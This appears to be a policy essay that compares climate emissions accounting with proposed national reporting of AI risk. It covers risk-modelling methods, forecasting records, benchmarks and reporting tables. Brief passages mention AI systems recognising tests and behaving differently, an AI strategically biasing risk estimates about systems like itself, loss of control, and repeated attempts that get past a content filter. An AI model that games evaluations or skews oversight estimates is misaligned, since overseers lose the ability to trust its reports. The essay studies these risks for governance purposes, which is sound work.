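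The UK government has revised its emissions projections both up and down. In the 2015 edition, it attributed 26 million tonnes of extra emissions to changes in its economic and population forecasts and, to a lesser extent, fuel prices. Savings of 16 million tonnes from updated policies partly offset this increase. *Energy and emissions projections 2022 to 2040* lowered the figures for every five-year period with a legal target, as did the next two editions, *Energy and emissions projections 2023 to 2050* and *Energy and emissions projections 2024 to 2050*. Three downward revisions in a row could mean that the forecasters were slow to learn, or that ministers kept adding policies. The 2023 edition still took its uncertainty ranges from modelling done for the 2018 edition.

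The EU also checks its members' projections before using them. ETC CM (2023), the expert centre that does the checking, reports fewer queries to governments with each round. This suggests that submissions are getting tidier, but nobody can know whether the projections are accurate until the year they cover.

Forecasters can, however, test their methods on past years. *Projection of global daily CO2 emissions in 2026* (2026) tested its method on five earlier years, found that the simulated ranges were too narrow to cover the actual errors in the annual totals, and used those errors to set a wider range. The method also predicted individual days better than a simple seasonal benchmark did, but predicted the annual total worse, because small daily errors in the same direction add up. National governments could run a similar test on their old projections, and the Paris rules would be easy to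 extend to cover such tests.

Longer forecasts are harder to score. *Mitigation efforts offset by economic growth* (2025) notes that the IPCC's emission scenarios carry no probabilities and are designed to span a wide range of possible futures. It contrasts them with a 2017 statistical forecast by Raftery and colleagues, which gave a 5 per cent chance of keeping warming below 2 °C on current trends. Such a forecast can be checked against past data, but it has only one outcome, decades away, and neither result would prove the 5 per cent wrong. *Europe's Climate Ambition Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls its EU projections a "current-trends counterfactual" rather than a forecast, because its model cannot predict shocks or sudden policy changes.

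### Targets measured from a baseline

Of the 79 parties whose progress the UNFCCC assessed in 2025, 28 had promised to cut emissions below a baseline, more than had chosen any other type of target. These baselines leave out most or all climate policies and usually rise over time, so these targets normally allow emissions to grow.

Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes in 2020 and assumes that, without new policies, emissions will grow by 5 per cent a year. Its baseline for 2030 is 163 million tonnes, and a promise to stay 20 per cent below that baseline allows 130 million. If slower economic growth holds the increase to 2.5 per cent a year, the country will emit 128 million tonnes. It will meet its target and can report a reduction of 35 million tonnes against the baseline without adopting any new policies.

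The first results are consistent with generous baselines. All 19 countries that the secretariat could assess against a baseline had emissions below it, and there was too little information to judge the other nine. Among countries that measure from a past year, 15 had moved closer to their targets and 7 further away. This contrast doesn't show that any particular baseline was inflated, because the pandemic may have lowered emissions and some of the 19 may have had effective policies.

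Under the Paris rules, a party need only describe how it constructed its baseline "to the extent possible". The lead reviewers added in May 2026 that review teams should ask whether the method behind each year's figures matches the one behind the target, and explain any inconsistency with the latest inventory. These checks can catch accounting mismatches but cannot establish how fast the economy would have grown.

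### Credits for destroying a waste gas

Baselines mattered more directly under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism. Projects in developing countries earned a credit for each tonne of carbon-dioxide equivalent they avoided relative to a baseline, and countries with Kyoto targets could buy the credits and emit more. An inflated baseline therefore raised the world's emissions. The developer calculated the baseline by an approved method and paid a private auditor to check it. The mechanism's executive board then decided whether to register the project.

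The best-known dispute concerned HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the values used at the time, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The baseline assumed that factories would otherwise release the gas, and the method capped the creditable amount at 3 per cent of HCFC-22 output. A factory making 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant could earn credits for 300 tonnes of HFC-23, equivalent to 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If it had run its process so that HFC-23 was only 1.5 per cent of HCFC-22 output, it would have earned half as much.

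Destroying HFC-23 was so cheap that the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, examined monitoring data from the registered projects and found that two plants had produced less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. When they could claim credits, they probably destroyed some gas that they would not otherwise have made.

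The objection concerns how much of the HFC-23 destruction deserved credit. It holds even though, as defenders could fairly reply, the factories had no legal duty to destroy the gas and most of the destruction was real. In 2011 the board cut the cap to 1 per cent, which would reduce the example factory's credits to 1.2 million. Existing projects could keep the old cap until their crediting periods came up for renewal. The EU stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013.

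The problem went beyond one gas. Cames and colleagues (2016), in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, judged that 85 per cent of the projects they covered were unlikely to deliver real reductions of the size claimed. Many were wind farms and dams that investors would probably have built anyway. This, too, is a judgement about a counterfactual, and the researchers had to rely on evidence such as how much the credits added to a project's profits.

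### What a forest would have done

In the Kyoto Protocol's second commitment period, from 2013 to 2020, countries with targets earned credits if their managed forests absorbed more carbon than a forest management reference level. Most countries set this level by projecting how their forests would develop under policies adopted before 2010, and expert teams assessed the proposals in 2011. Predicting heavy logging lowered a country's expected removals, so if the logging didn't happen, the country earned credits without having acted to increase removals.

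The parties had a good argument for projecting reference levels. Forests absorb less carbon as they age, so a comparison with 1990 would have penalised countries for having planted trees long ago. The parties limited the damage from bad projections by capping the credits at 3.5 per cent of a country's base-year emissions. A country that had emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year could gain credits for no more than 3.5 million tonnes a year.

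The rules also required technical corrections. Suppose a country sets its reference level at a net removal of 20 million tonnes a year and later reports 25 million, for a credit of 5 million. If part of the difference comes from better measurements of tree growth, which would have put the reference level at 23 million, the credit falls to 2 million. The correction ensures that the reference level and the reported removals are calculated by the same method, without changing the assumption about future logging.

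*Science-based approach for credible accounting of mitigation in managed forests* (Grassi, Pilli and colleagues, 2018) proposed leaving expected changes in policy or demand out of forest baselines. A country would instead project how its forests would age if foresters kept managing them as they had in a documented past period. The EU adopted this approach in 2018, with 2000 to 2009 as the period, so such changes could no longer make a country's baseline easier to meet.

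Developing countries that seek payment for avoiding deforestation propose their own reference levels, the baselines used to measure their reductions. Two land-use experts assess each proposal for the UNFCCC, but they are not allowed to judge the domestic policies behind it. Brazil based its reference level for the Amazon on average past emissions. For 2011 to 2015, the average covered 1996 to 2010, when about 16,600 square kilometres were cleared each year. Annual clearing had already fallen to about 7,000 square kilometres by 2010 and was about 5,000 in 2014, so much of the credited reduction happened before the period began. Brazil's defenders can answer that its own policies had caused much of the fall, and that updating the average at once would have penalised the country for reducing deforestation.

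A baseline set at the historical average offers little reward to a country that has hardly cleared any forest. Guyana was losing about 0.03 per cent of its forest a year, so Guyana and Norway agreed on a reference level of 0.275 per cent, midway between that rate and an average for developing countries. They negotiated this figure so that Guyana could earn money by keeping its forest, and it was hardly a prediction of how much forest the country would lose.

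*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West and colleagues, 2023) compared private forest projects with similar areas of unprotected forest. It found that of the 89 million credits 18 projects expected to generate by 2020, only 5.4 million, or 6 per cent, matched a reduction in deforestation. Verra, which certified many such projects, objected that the comparison areas were poorly matched to the projects. It nonetheless replaced its method in 2023 with one that draws baselines from data on a whole region, which gives developers less room to choose a comparison that favours their project.

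Each of these corrections relied on evidence about what would have happened otherwise, which came from factories in months without credits, forest outside a project's boundary, or a better survey of the same trees. Because the method was shared, people could see which number to challenge and where to enter the new one. Where no such evidence was available, as with the growth rate behind a national baseline, an agreed format let other governments see the assumption but did not help them judge whether it was right. The same would be true of the assumptions in an AI risk model.

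## What states could report about AI: a probability of catastrophe or measured indicators

A government could report on AI by calculating a risk figure, such as the chance that AI contributes to a catastrophe in the coming year or the amount of harm to expect. Or it could report measured indicators, such as test results and numbers of incidents, and leave readers to judge what they imply. Emission inventories contain both kinds of number, since they report activity data and the emissions that compilers calculate from them.

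### A risk figure in six steps

SaferAI, a research organisation, has developed a six-step method for calculating how much harm to expect from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method, which is intended for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. When the paper appeared, the method had been tested in depth only on cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) reports that test.

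In step one, the modellers choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method of attack. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations. They discard the implausible ones, favour those with historical precedents and add a few in which AI might make something new possible. The cyber study ended up with nine scenarios.

In step two, the modellers break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. They then divide the chance of success into stages. Narrow stages are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most. But experts who estimate a narrow stage may each imagine a different attack, and their combined estimates may not match any possible attack. The modellers therefore stop dividing once an expert can estimate each stage.

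Step three is to estimate the risk without AI from incident records, case studies and expert review. To test the review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, who objected to all three. They tested only one reviewer, but the IPCC's interview procedure for inventories includes no such test. This step hardly applies to loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its operators' direction, because that risk has no equivalent without AI.

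In step four, the modellers pick an indicator of AI ability for each factor, usually a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a score. The tasks must resemble what the scenario requires, researchers must accept the benchmark as a good measure, and the best AI systems must still fail much of it.

In step five, experts estimate how the benchmark relates to the factor. The modellers ask them what value the factor would have if a particular task were the hardest that an AI system could reliably solve. Each expert gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. The experts then discuss their answers together and revise them, whereas the IPCC prefers separate interviews. A scenario with ten factors and five levels of ability requires 50 estimates from each expert, which can take up to a month of part-time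 work. The cyber study invited 43 experts, and the nine who accepted covered one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model simulate five different experts.

Step six combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which inventory compilers use when uncertainties are large. Each run uses all the factors from one expert, so that a pessimist's high estimates stay together. The result is a range of values for the expected yearly harm.

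### A worked example

The figures below are invented and do not describe any real kind of attack. For one scenario, the calculation is:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success

| Term | Without AI | With AI | Nearest counterpart in an inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 50 | 60 | Activity data (number of farms) |
| Attempts per actor per year | 4 | 6 | Activity data (cows per farm) |
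| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | Part of the emission factor |
| Harm per success | $10 million | $12 million | Part of the emission factor |
| Expected harm per year | $40 million | $130 million | Emissions |

If success requires getting through three stages, the 2 per cent chance of success might come from chances of 50, 20 and 20 per cent at the individual stages. If AI raised the first two to 60 and 25 per cent, the overall chance would be 3 per cent. None of the four terms rises by more than half, but the expected harm more than triples because the terms are multiplied together.

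The first two terms multiply to give the number of attempts, which rises from 200 to 360 and corresponds to the number of cows in a herd. The last two multiply to give the average harm per attempt, which rises from $200,000 to $360,000 and corresponds to the methane per cow. Attempts are harder to count than cows because many failed attacks leave no record. Researchers can measure a cow's methane in a respiration chamber, but they have to rely on expert judgement to estimate the harm per attempt with future AI.

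The errors in the four terms also compound. Suppose each term could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, independently of the others. Combining these errors as inventory compilers do, but on a logarithmic scale, gives an overall error of a factor of 2^√4, or 4. The expected harm could then be anywhere from about $32 million to $520 million.

The errors are probably not independent, because more people will attempt an attack if AI makes success more likely. Suppose AI is equally likely to help a little, giving 40 actors and a 2 per cent success rate, or a lot, giving 80 actors and a 4 per cent success rate. The averages are still 60 actors and 3 per cent, but the expected harm rises from $130 million to $144 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge leaving out this link to keep the calculation manageable.

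A figure for catastrophe would need a different calculation, because an average can hide rare disasters. A 1 per cent yearly chance of $100 billion in damage has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 billion. If *n* independent attempts each have a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is:

P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, ten attempts a year give about a 1 per cent chance of at least one success. Twenty attempts at 0.3 per cent give about 6 per cent. The method is weakest for risks that consist mostly of rare, extreme events. Its ranges describe uncertainty about average harm, so Murray and colleagues expect it to underestimate these risks and recommend modelling them separately.

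The cyber study also shows how far estimates can diverge. In the scenario that both human and AI-simulated experts assessed, the two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers to help experts find where they disagree, which is also a good reason for governments to publish each factor as well as the result.

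### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the limits that AI companies set for themselves. Most company safety frameworks use a yes-or-no test of ability, often with undefined words such as "meaningful". If a model falls just short of the limit, the company treats it as safe, however many smaller abilities it has gained. A few limits contain numbers. For example, the developer Magic set one at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks.

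Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from "ability" to "attack succeeds" means the probability of success depends on ability. When there is new evidence about one variable, a program updates the probabilities of the others.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts put the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 30 per cent. A test detects the ability 90 per cent of the time when it is present, and gives a false alarm 20 per cent of the time when it is absent. After a positive result, Bayes' rule gives:

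P(ability | positive) = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%

If the chance of serious harm is 10 per cent with the ability and 1 per cent without it, the test result raises the overall chance from 3.7 to 6.9 per cent. A yes-or-no limit would have treated the model as harmless before the test and dangerous after it.

The two proposals overlap because both use Bayesian networks. Murray and colleagues model one chain of attack at a time and express the result as a sum of money. Jackson and colleagues propose a network that includes defences and other influences and gives the probability of crossing a threshold. It could show which defence would reduce the risk most, or which advance in AI would increase it most.

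A broader network needs more numbers. A yes-or-no variable that depends on five others needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. A chain of four factors would be much easier for an international reviewer to check. Jackson and colleagues note that useful networks exist for other fields with little data, such as ship collisions. But ships change slowly enough that old evidence stays relevant for years.

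### What modellers say is missing

Some of the people behind both proposals took part in a workshop of 22 experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports the problems the participants identified. Its lead authors developed the methods in question, so its criticisms are hard to dismiss as hostility to risk modelling.

Any set of scenarios covers only part of the risk. Adding up the estimates for each scenario may therefore give a lower bound, which can help a government choose between defences but cannot show that the risk is tolerable. The sum may not even be a lower bound, because it could be too high if the scenarios overlap or the experts overestimate them. An inventory compiler can mark a missing source "NE" (not estimated) because the IPCC lists the sources to look for. There is no agreed list for AI, and loss of control has few past events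 on which to base one.

Benchmark scores are also hard to convert into the factors of a risk model. A score can show that an AI model has an ability, but not how often people will use it or what harm will follow. Developers may train a model on the test questions, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Experts estimate what the scores don't measure, but their estimates are uncertain too.

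The factors also depend on one another in ways that are hard to estimate. Five factors have 10 possible pairwise links, and ten factors have 45. Most current models assume that the factors are independent, although an AI system that improves at one stage of an attack will probably improve at others. Including the links in a model would require more judgements, so a more detailed model could be less reliable.

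The most serious problem is that these models are hard to validate. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that these models describe have not happened. A year without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence. If one model puts the yearly chance at 1 per cent and another at 5 per cent, such a year is 99 per cent likely under the first and 95 per cent likely under the second. Ten such years in a row would be about 90 and 60 per cent likely, which would still not settle which model is right, and AI would have changed greatly in the meantime.

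Researchers can, however, test parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, they give some volunteers access to an AI system, withhold it from others and compare how well the two groups do on a task. Suppose that, in the risk model, AI raises the chance of getting through a stage from 50 to 60 per cent. With 200 volunteers in each group, the measured difference would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±10 percentage points, so the study could only just detect the effect. A study with 20 people in each group would be far too small to detect it. A result that matched the estimate would support that one number, as a methane measurement supports one emission factor, but it would not show that the whole risk model is right.

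Murray and colleagues suggest publishing predictions before such studies begin. They say that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers should recheck their assumptions. This check works better for common crimes than for catastrophes.

The workshop participants expected states and researchers to need several models. Two models might estimate the yearly harm from an attack at $50 million and $500 million, yet both show that one defence would prevent more harm than another. That ranking can be enough to guide spending on defences, but it can't settle whether a country has met a treaty limit of $100 million, because the estimated harm is below the limit in one model and five times the limit in the other.

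### How good the forecasters are

Because so much depends on judgement, forecasters' records matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a tournament the institute held in 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Of 172 questions, 38 now have answers.

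Four of these concerned AI progress, and both groups underestimated it. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. For a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent. All four results reflect the same rapid progress in AI, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50.

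Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which supports using a panel. But individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions also had no clear relationship with their beliefs about long-term catastrophe. States therefore could not settle a disagreement about the risk by listening to whoever had been right about recent AI progress. A relationship might appear when more questions resolve in 2030.

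AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a direct contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point gap could easily be chance. The choice of systems still matters, since a team of all 274 AI entrants trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

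This progress could make expert panels much cheaper. The AI-simulated experts in the cyber study used a model from 2025, so current systems may not share their weaknesses. But accuracy on company results or elections doesn't prove accuracy on catastrophes, where neither people nor machines get feedback. The systems would also have an unusual conflict of interest, because they would be estimating the danger from systems like themselves. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems might bias such estimates strategically, and recommend combining them with human oversight.

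### What governments could measure instead

Measured indicators avoid the long chain of judgements needed to estimate a probability of catastrophe. A state could report how much computing power developers used to train their largest models, how those models scored on standard tests, how many serious incidents occurred and which safeguards were in place.

Developers already have to disclose some of this to governments or the public:

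- California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Its law defines catastrophic risk by harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).
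- The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents.

These duties fall on companies, and none produces a national total. The EU's code of practice asks developers to model and estimate systemic risks using state-of-the-art methods, but Jackson and colleagues observe that it does not define those methods. Two companies could therefore follow the code and still give estimates that cannot be compared.

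Incident counts also depend on the definition of an incident. If California and New York define it differently, their counts will differ even when the same companies operate in both states. A country with 40 reported incidents may have worse AI systems than a country with 5, or it may only have better reporting. Records of cyberattacks often leave out whether the attacker used AI.

Computing power is easier to measure, since it depends on the number of chips and how long they run, but it does not determine how much harm a model can do. Suppose a developer in one country trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and lets only vetted customers use it. A developer in another country uses a tenth as much computing power and lets anyone download the model. The second model could easily be more dangerous. The expected harm from a given amount of computing power would also change whenever developers learned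 to train models more efficiently.

Counting safeguards has a similar weakness. A government could report that every large model has a filter for harmful requests, but that would not show how well the filters work. Even a filter that stops 99 per cent of such requests may offer little protection against a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

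### Getting the same test result twice, and keeping the test

Standard tests come closest to measuring what states want to know, but two laboratories may get different results from the same model. In November 2024, the international network of government AI safety institutes held its first joint test, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to the US Commerce Department's fact sheet, small differences in method and techniques for optimising the model could affect the results. States would therefore have to agree not only on the questions but also on the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools the model can use.

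Short tests are also imprecise. One benchmark in the cyber study has 40 tasks. If these are a random sample of tasks that test the skill, a score of 50 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±15 percentage points, so two countries that report 45 and 55 per cent may have equally capable models.

Tests also stop being useful much faster than emission factors do. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best AI score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A test that nearly every new model passes can no longer be used to compare them. FrontierMath does not measure danger, but tests of dangerous abilities can become too easy in the same way. On the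 40-task benchmark, Murray and colleagues put an earlier Anthropic model at about 20 per cent and a later one from the same year at about 60 per cent.

Saturation affects the risk figure too, because Murray and colleagues base their estimates on benchmarks. When a benchmark saturates, experts have to re-estimate every factor that depended on it. One scenario can take up to a month of work, so a set of nine could be out of date before the experts finish.

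States could keep a consistent series by running each new test on older models, much as inventory compilers recalculate earlier years. Suppose the best model of 2025 scored 40 per cent on the old test but scores only 10 per cent on a harder replacement, while the best model of 2026 scores 45 per cent on the replacement. On the same test, scores rose from 10 to 45 per cent, but comparing the 2026 score with the original 40 per cent would suggest almost no progress. Governments could make the same-test comparison only if developers kept their old models available for testing.

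### A sample reporting table

A common table could hold both kinds of number, with tiers showing how strong the evidence is. In the sketch below, Tier 1 entries come from developers' own reports. Tier 2 entries come from a national institute that repeats the agreed test or applies an agreed model with national data. Tier 3 entries come from controlled trials and similarly demanding studies. The country and all its figures are invented.

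| Line | Unit | Tier | Entry for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | Operations | 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Cyber test, 2025 version | Tasks solved | 2 | 97% (saturated) |
| Cyber test, 2026 version | Tasks solved | 2 | 62% (repeat runs 57–66%) |
| Biology test | Tasks solved | – | NE |
| Help to novices in a trial | Change in success rate | 3 | +10 points (± 10) |
| Serious incidents, developers | Number | 1 | 14 |
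| Serious incidents, cloud companies | Number | – | IE |
| Harmful requests blocked | Share | 2 | C |
| Large models anyone can download | Number | 1 | NO |
| Expected harm, scenario A | $ million a year | 2 | 130 (32–520) |
| Chance of catastrophe, all scenarios | Per cent a year | – | NE |

The notation keys have the same meanings as in an inventory. Here "NE" (not estimated) means that nobody has run the biology test, "IE" (included elsewhere) means that the developers' line already includes the cloud companies' incidents, and "NO" (not occurring) means that no developer in the country has released a large model for anyone to download. The result for blocked requests is marked "C" (confidential) because publishing it could help people find a weakness.

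The line for scenario A would need a background table listing the four factors from the worked example. A government that thought a 3 per cent chance of success was too high could enter 2 per cent and get about $86 million.

The last line is the hardest to fill. Murray and colleagues say they could not produce a figure for total risk because their scenarios had to be so detailed. A state could still enter the median forecast of an expert panel, but other governments could check it only by asking another panel. Entering "NE" (not estimated) would be more honest for now and would leave the line open for a better method.

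The table would also need a rule for deciding which country reports a model. A company might have its headquarters in one country, train its model in another and sell access in many others. Without a rule, two governments might both report the same model, or each might leave it to the other. Greenhouse-gas inventories have a similar rule for petrol, which assigns the emissions to the country where the fuel is sold. For AI, states could report the computing power of data centres on their territory, the test results of developers based there and the incidents that cause harm there.

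## The argument from the climate precedent, premise by premise

Governments could fill in parts of such a table with tests and records that already exist. Whether they should agree on one because a similar system worked for greenhouse gases depends on this argument:

1. States agreed how to count emissions before and while they agreed on limits, and the common count made limits easier to agree.
2. They managed this mainly because of the procedure (a shared equation, default factors, common tables and expert review), and less because emissions are easy to observe.
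3. The same procedure can work for AI risk.
4. States would take part, although other governments could use the figures against them.

So states should start building a common method for AI risk now.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about climate history, while 3 and 4 are predictions about AI. The "now" in the conclusion needs separate support, because all four premises could be true and it might still be better to wait.

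### Proposals that draw on the climate regime

The proposals below all draw on climate policy, but mostly on the IPCC's assessment reports or carbon markets, and hardly at all on inventories.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a body that produces such assessments for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members published their first findings in July 2026. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) surveys research on subjects from cyberattacks to child safety. It describes a gap that a common method would fill: jurisdictions have "no comparable evaluation standards", and AI companies define their own risk thresholds without outside verification. The report does not estimate the risk in any country or offer a method for doing so. The panel's next annual report will go to a meeting of governments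 in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute founded by the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio.

In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, written before the panel began work, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University describes how the UN monitors other risks:

| Who collects the data | Who analyses them | Example |
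|---|---|---|
| UN | UN, for the whole world | IPCC assessment reports |
| UN | UN, country by country | Ratings of food insecurity |
| Governments | Governments, then the UN compiles the results | Monitoring of epidemic risks |
| UN | Governments | The World Bank's climate data portal |

Fournier-Tombs expected the panel to start with a global survey, which it did, and suggested adding national assessments later. The article uses the IPCC as its climate example, but emission inventories belong in the third row, because governments compile and the UN collects them. Fournier-Tombs lists the drawbacks of that approach as uneven quality, late reports and differences in how countries apply the method. The climate regime has worked on those problems for three decades, using tiers, common tables and expert review.

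An earlier proposal came out of a workshop in July 2024. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) recommended two reports. UN member states would help write a broad one every few years, as they do at the IPCC, and independent scientists would write a narrower one on advanced AI every year. They warned that a UN report by scientists alone might dilute the material on risk without gaining the political weight that governments' involvement brings. The UN has since chosen something close to this scientists-only model, because the panel's members serve in a personal capacity and control the text.

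The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes closer to a common method. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work. They treat the IPCC as a blueprint for assessing risk under great uncertainty, but conclude that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions. They want regular joint tests of the most advanced models, with published results, and shared testing platforms. They also want major economies to recognise one another's test results for high-risk uses.

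Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* starts from emissions trading. A regulator would cap the computing power available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would trade permits to use it. A developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run.

### Premise 1: counting together made limits easier to agree

Binding emissions targets came after the first inventory guidelines, but governments had set looser goals before then, so they may have paid for the inventories because they already wanted to limit emissions. If so, a common method for measuring AI risk could go unused until governments want limits on AI.

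The counting plausibly helped, however. When the parties met in Kyoto in 1997, the IPCC's estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 °C. A government that believed the low figure and one that believed the high figure could still sign the same percentage cut, because both counted a tonne in the same way. Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding a necessary precondition for progress on climate change, but Perlo dates the very strong scientific consensus on human responsibility to 2001, four years after Kyoto. If that date is right, states needed to agree on how to count emissions more than on how dangerous the emissions were.

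The European carbon market, which opened in 2005, set limits on emissions before good counts were available. Governments had national inventories but few reliable figures for individual plants, so they set the first caps largely by guesswork. Christoph recalls that they issued too many permits and the price crashed. In 2006, the first verified figures showed that plants had emitted less than their permits allowed, and by the end of 2007 those permits were almost worthless. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47 per cent.

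This case supports the premise only in part. Bad data made the cap useless but did not stop governments from agreeing on it. The bad data may even have helped them agree, since few companies object to a cap above their actual emissions. Better data can make a limit both more effective and harder to negotiate.

The counting also doesn't have to begin years before the limits do. The Montreal Protocol limits each country's consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Negotiators could do both at once because a small number of companies made the chemicals and knew how much they sold.

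Critics of the climate precedent often point to its results. Perlo notes that the Kyoto Protocol failed to stem global emissions, and that governments needed 21 annual conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, whose central targets are not binding. This record is a good reason not to expect a common count to cut emissions, but the premise is about reaching agreement. The history supports a modest version of the premise, that states must agree how to count before they can write a numerical limit that every party will read the same way.

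### Premise 2: the procedure mattered more than easy observation

Governments had taxed and metered fuel for decades before work on the method began. The International Energy Agency, which helped to write the first compendium, already collected energy statistics from its members, and chemists knew the carbon content of the main fuels to within a few per cent. A sceptic could say that the IPCC only organised what governments already knew. The atmosphere also provided a check that nobody could fake.

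The atmospheric check probably mattered less than the statistics. It works poorly for carbon dioxide, expert reviewers do not use it, and the British comparisons described earlier came well after Kyoto.

Emission sources with poor data help show how much governments relied on the agreed procedure rather than on the statistics. Parties to the Kyoto Protocol counted nitrous oxide from farm soils towards binding totals, although the default factor for fertiliser has a tenfold range. They could not observe these emissions well, so they must have relied in large part on the agreed procedure. Land use suggests that the procedure was not always enough, because governments limited how much depended on the result. Negotiators left most of the land-use rules unfinished in 1997, and later capped the credits that a country could earn from managing its forests.

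They could also tolerate bad estimates for soils because coal, oil and gas, which they could estimate well, dominated most national totals. In an AI inventory, most entries would be as uncertain as those for soils, with no large, well-estimated category to make the total reliable.

Computing power comes closest. Christoph points out that cloud companies already meter, log and bill it, and compares this with measuring carbon at a smokestack. Fuel is a better comparison, because companies buy both fuel and computing time and record the purchases in their accounts. But no government collects computing records the way it collects fuel statistics. The United Nations panel reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. That figure comes from outside researchers and leaves out clusters they do not know about.

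Existing counts of harm are even weaker. The World Internet Conference cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, based on an OECD monitor. The monitor relies on news reports, so an unknown share of the rise reflects journalists' growing interest in AI.

Governments could build better statistics. The UN panel recommends giving national statistical offices more access to developers' data so that they can measure AI's economic effects, and estimating risk would require the same kind of access. Building these statistics would take longer and cost more than writing a manual. The climate precedent makes the task look easier than it is because greenhouse-gas inventories could rely on existing energy statistics.

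### Premise 3: the same procedure can work for AI risk

A national greenhouse-gas inventory reports tonnes of emissions, and other scientists estimate the damage per tonne. Climate negotiators never required governments to report how much harm their emissions would do, so governments could count emissions together while they disagreed about the danger. A table of AI risk, however, would contain the disputed quantity itself. Two governments that disagree about whether an AI system could escape human control cannot settle on a figure for that risk by agreeing on the table's format.

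Christoph tries to avoid the problem by counting computing power, but acknowledges that "Compute is not harm", so the proposal multiplies each developer's computing power by a risk factor that independent evaluators would help to set. Suppose two developers each plan a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. One has a factor of 0.75 and needs permits for 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, while the other has a factor of 1.5 and needs permits for 3 × 10²⁶. The permits still depend on a common method for judging risk, because if evaluators in another country would give the second developer a factor of 0.75, it could move its run there and need half as many permits.

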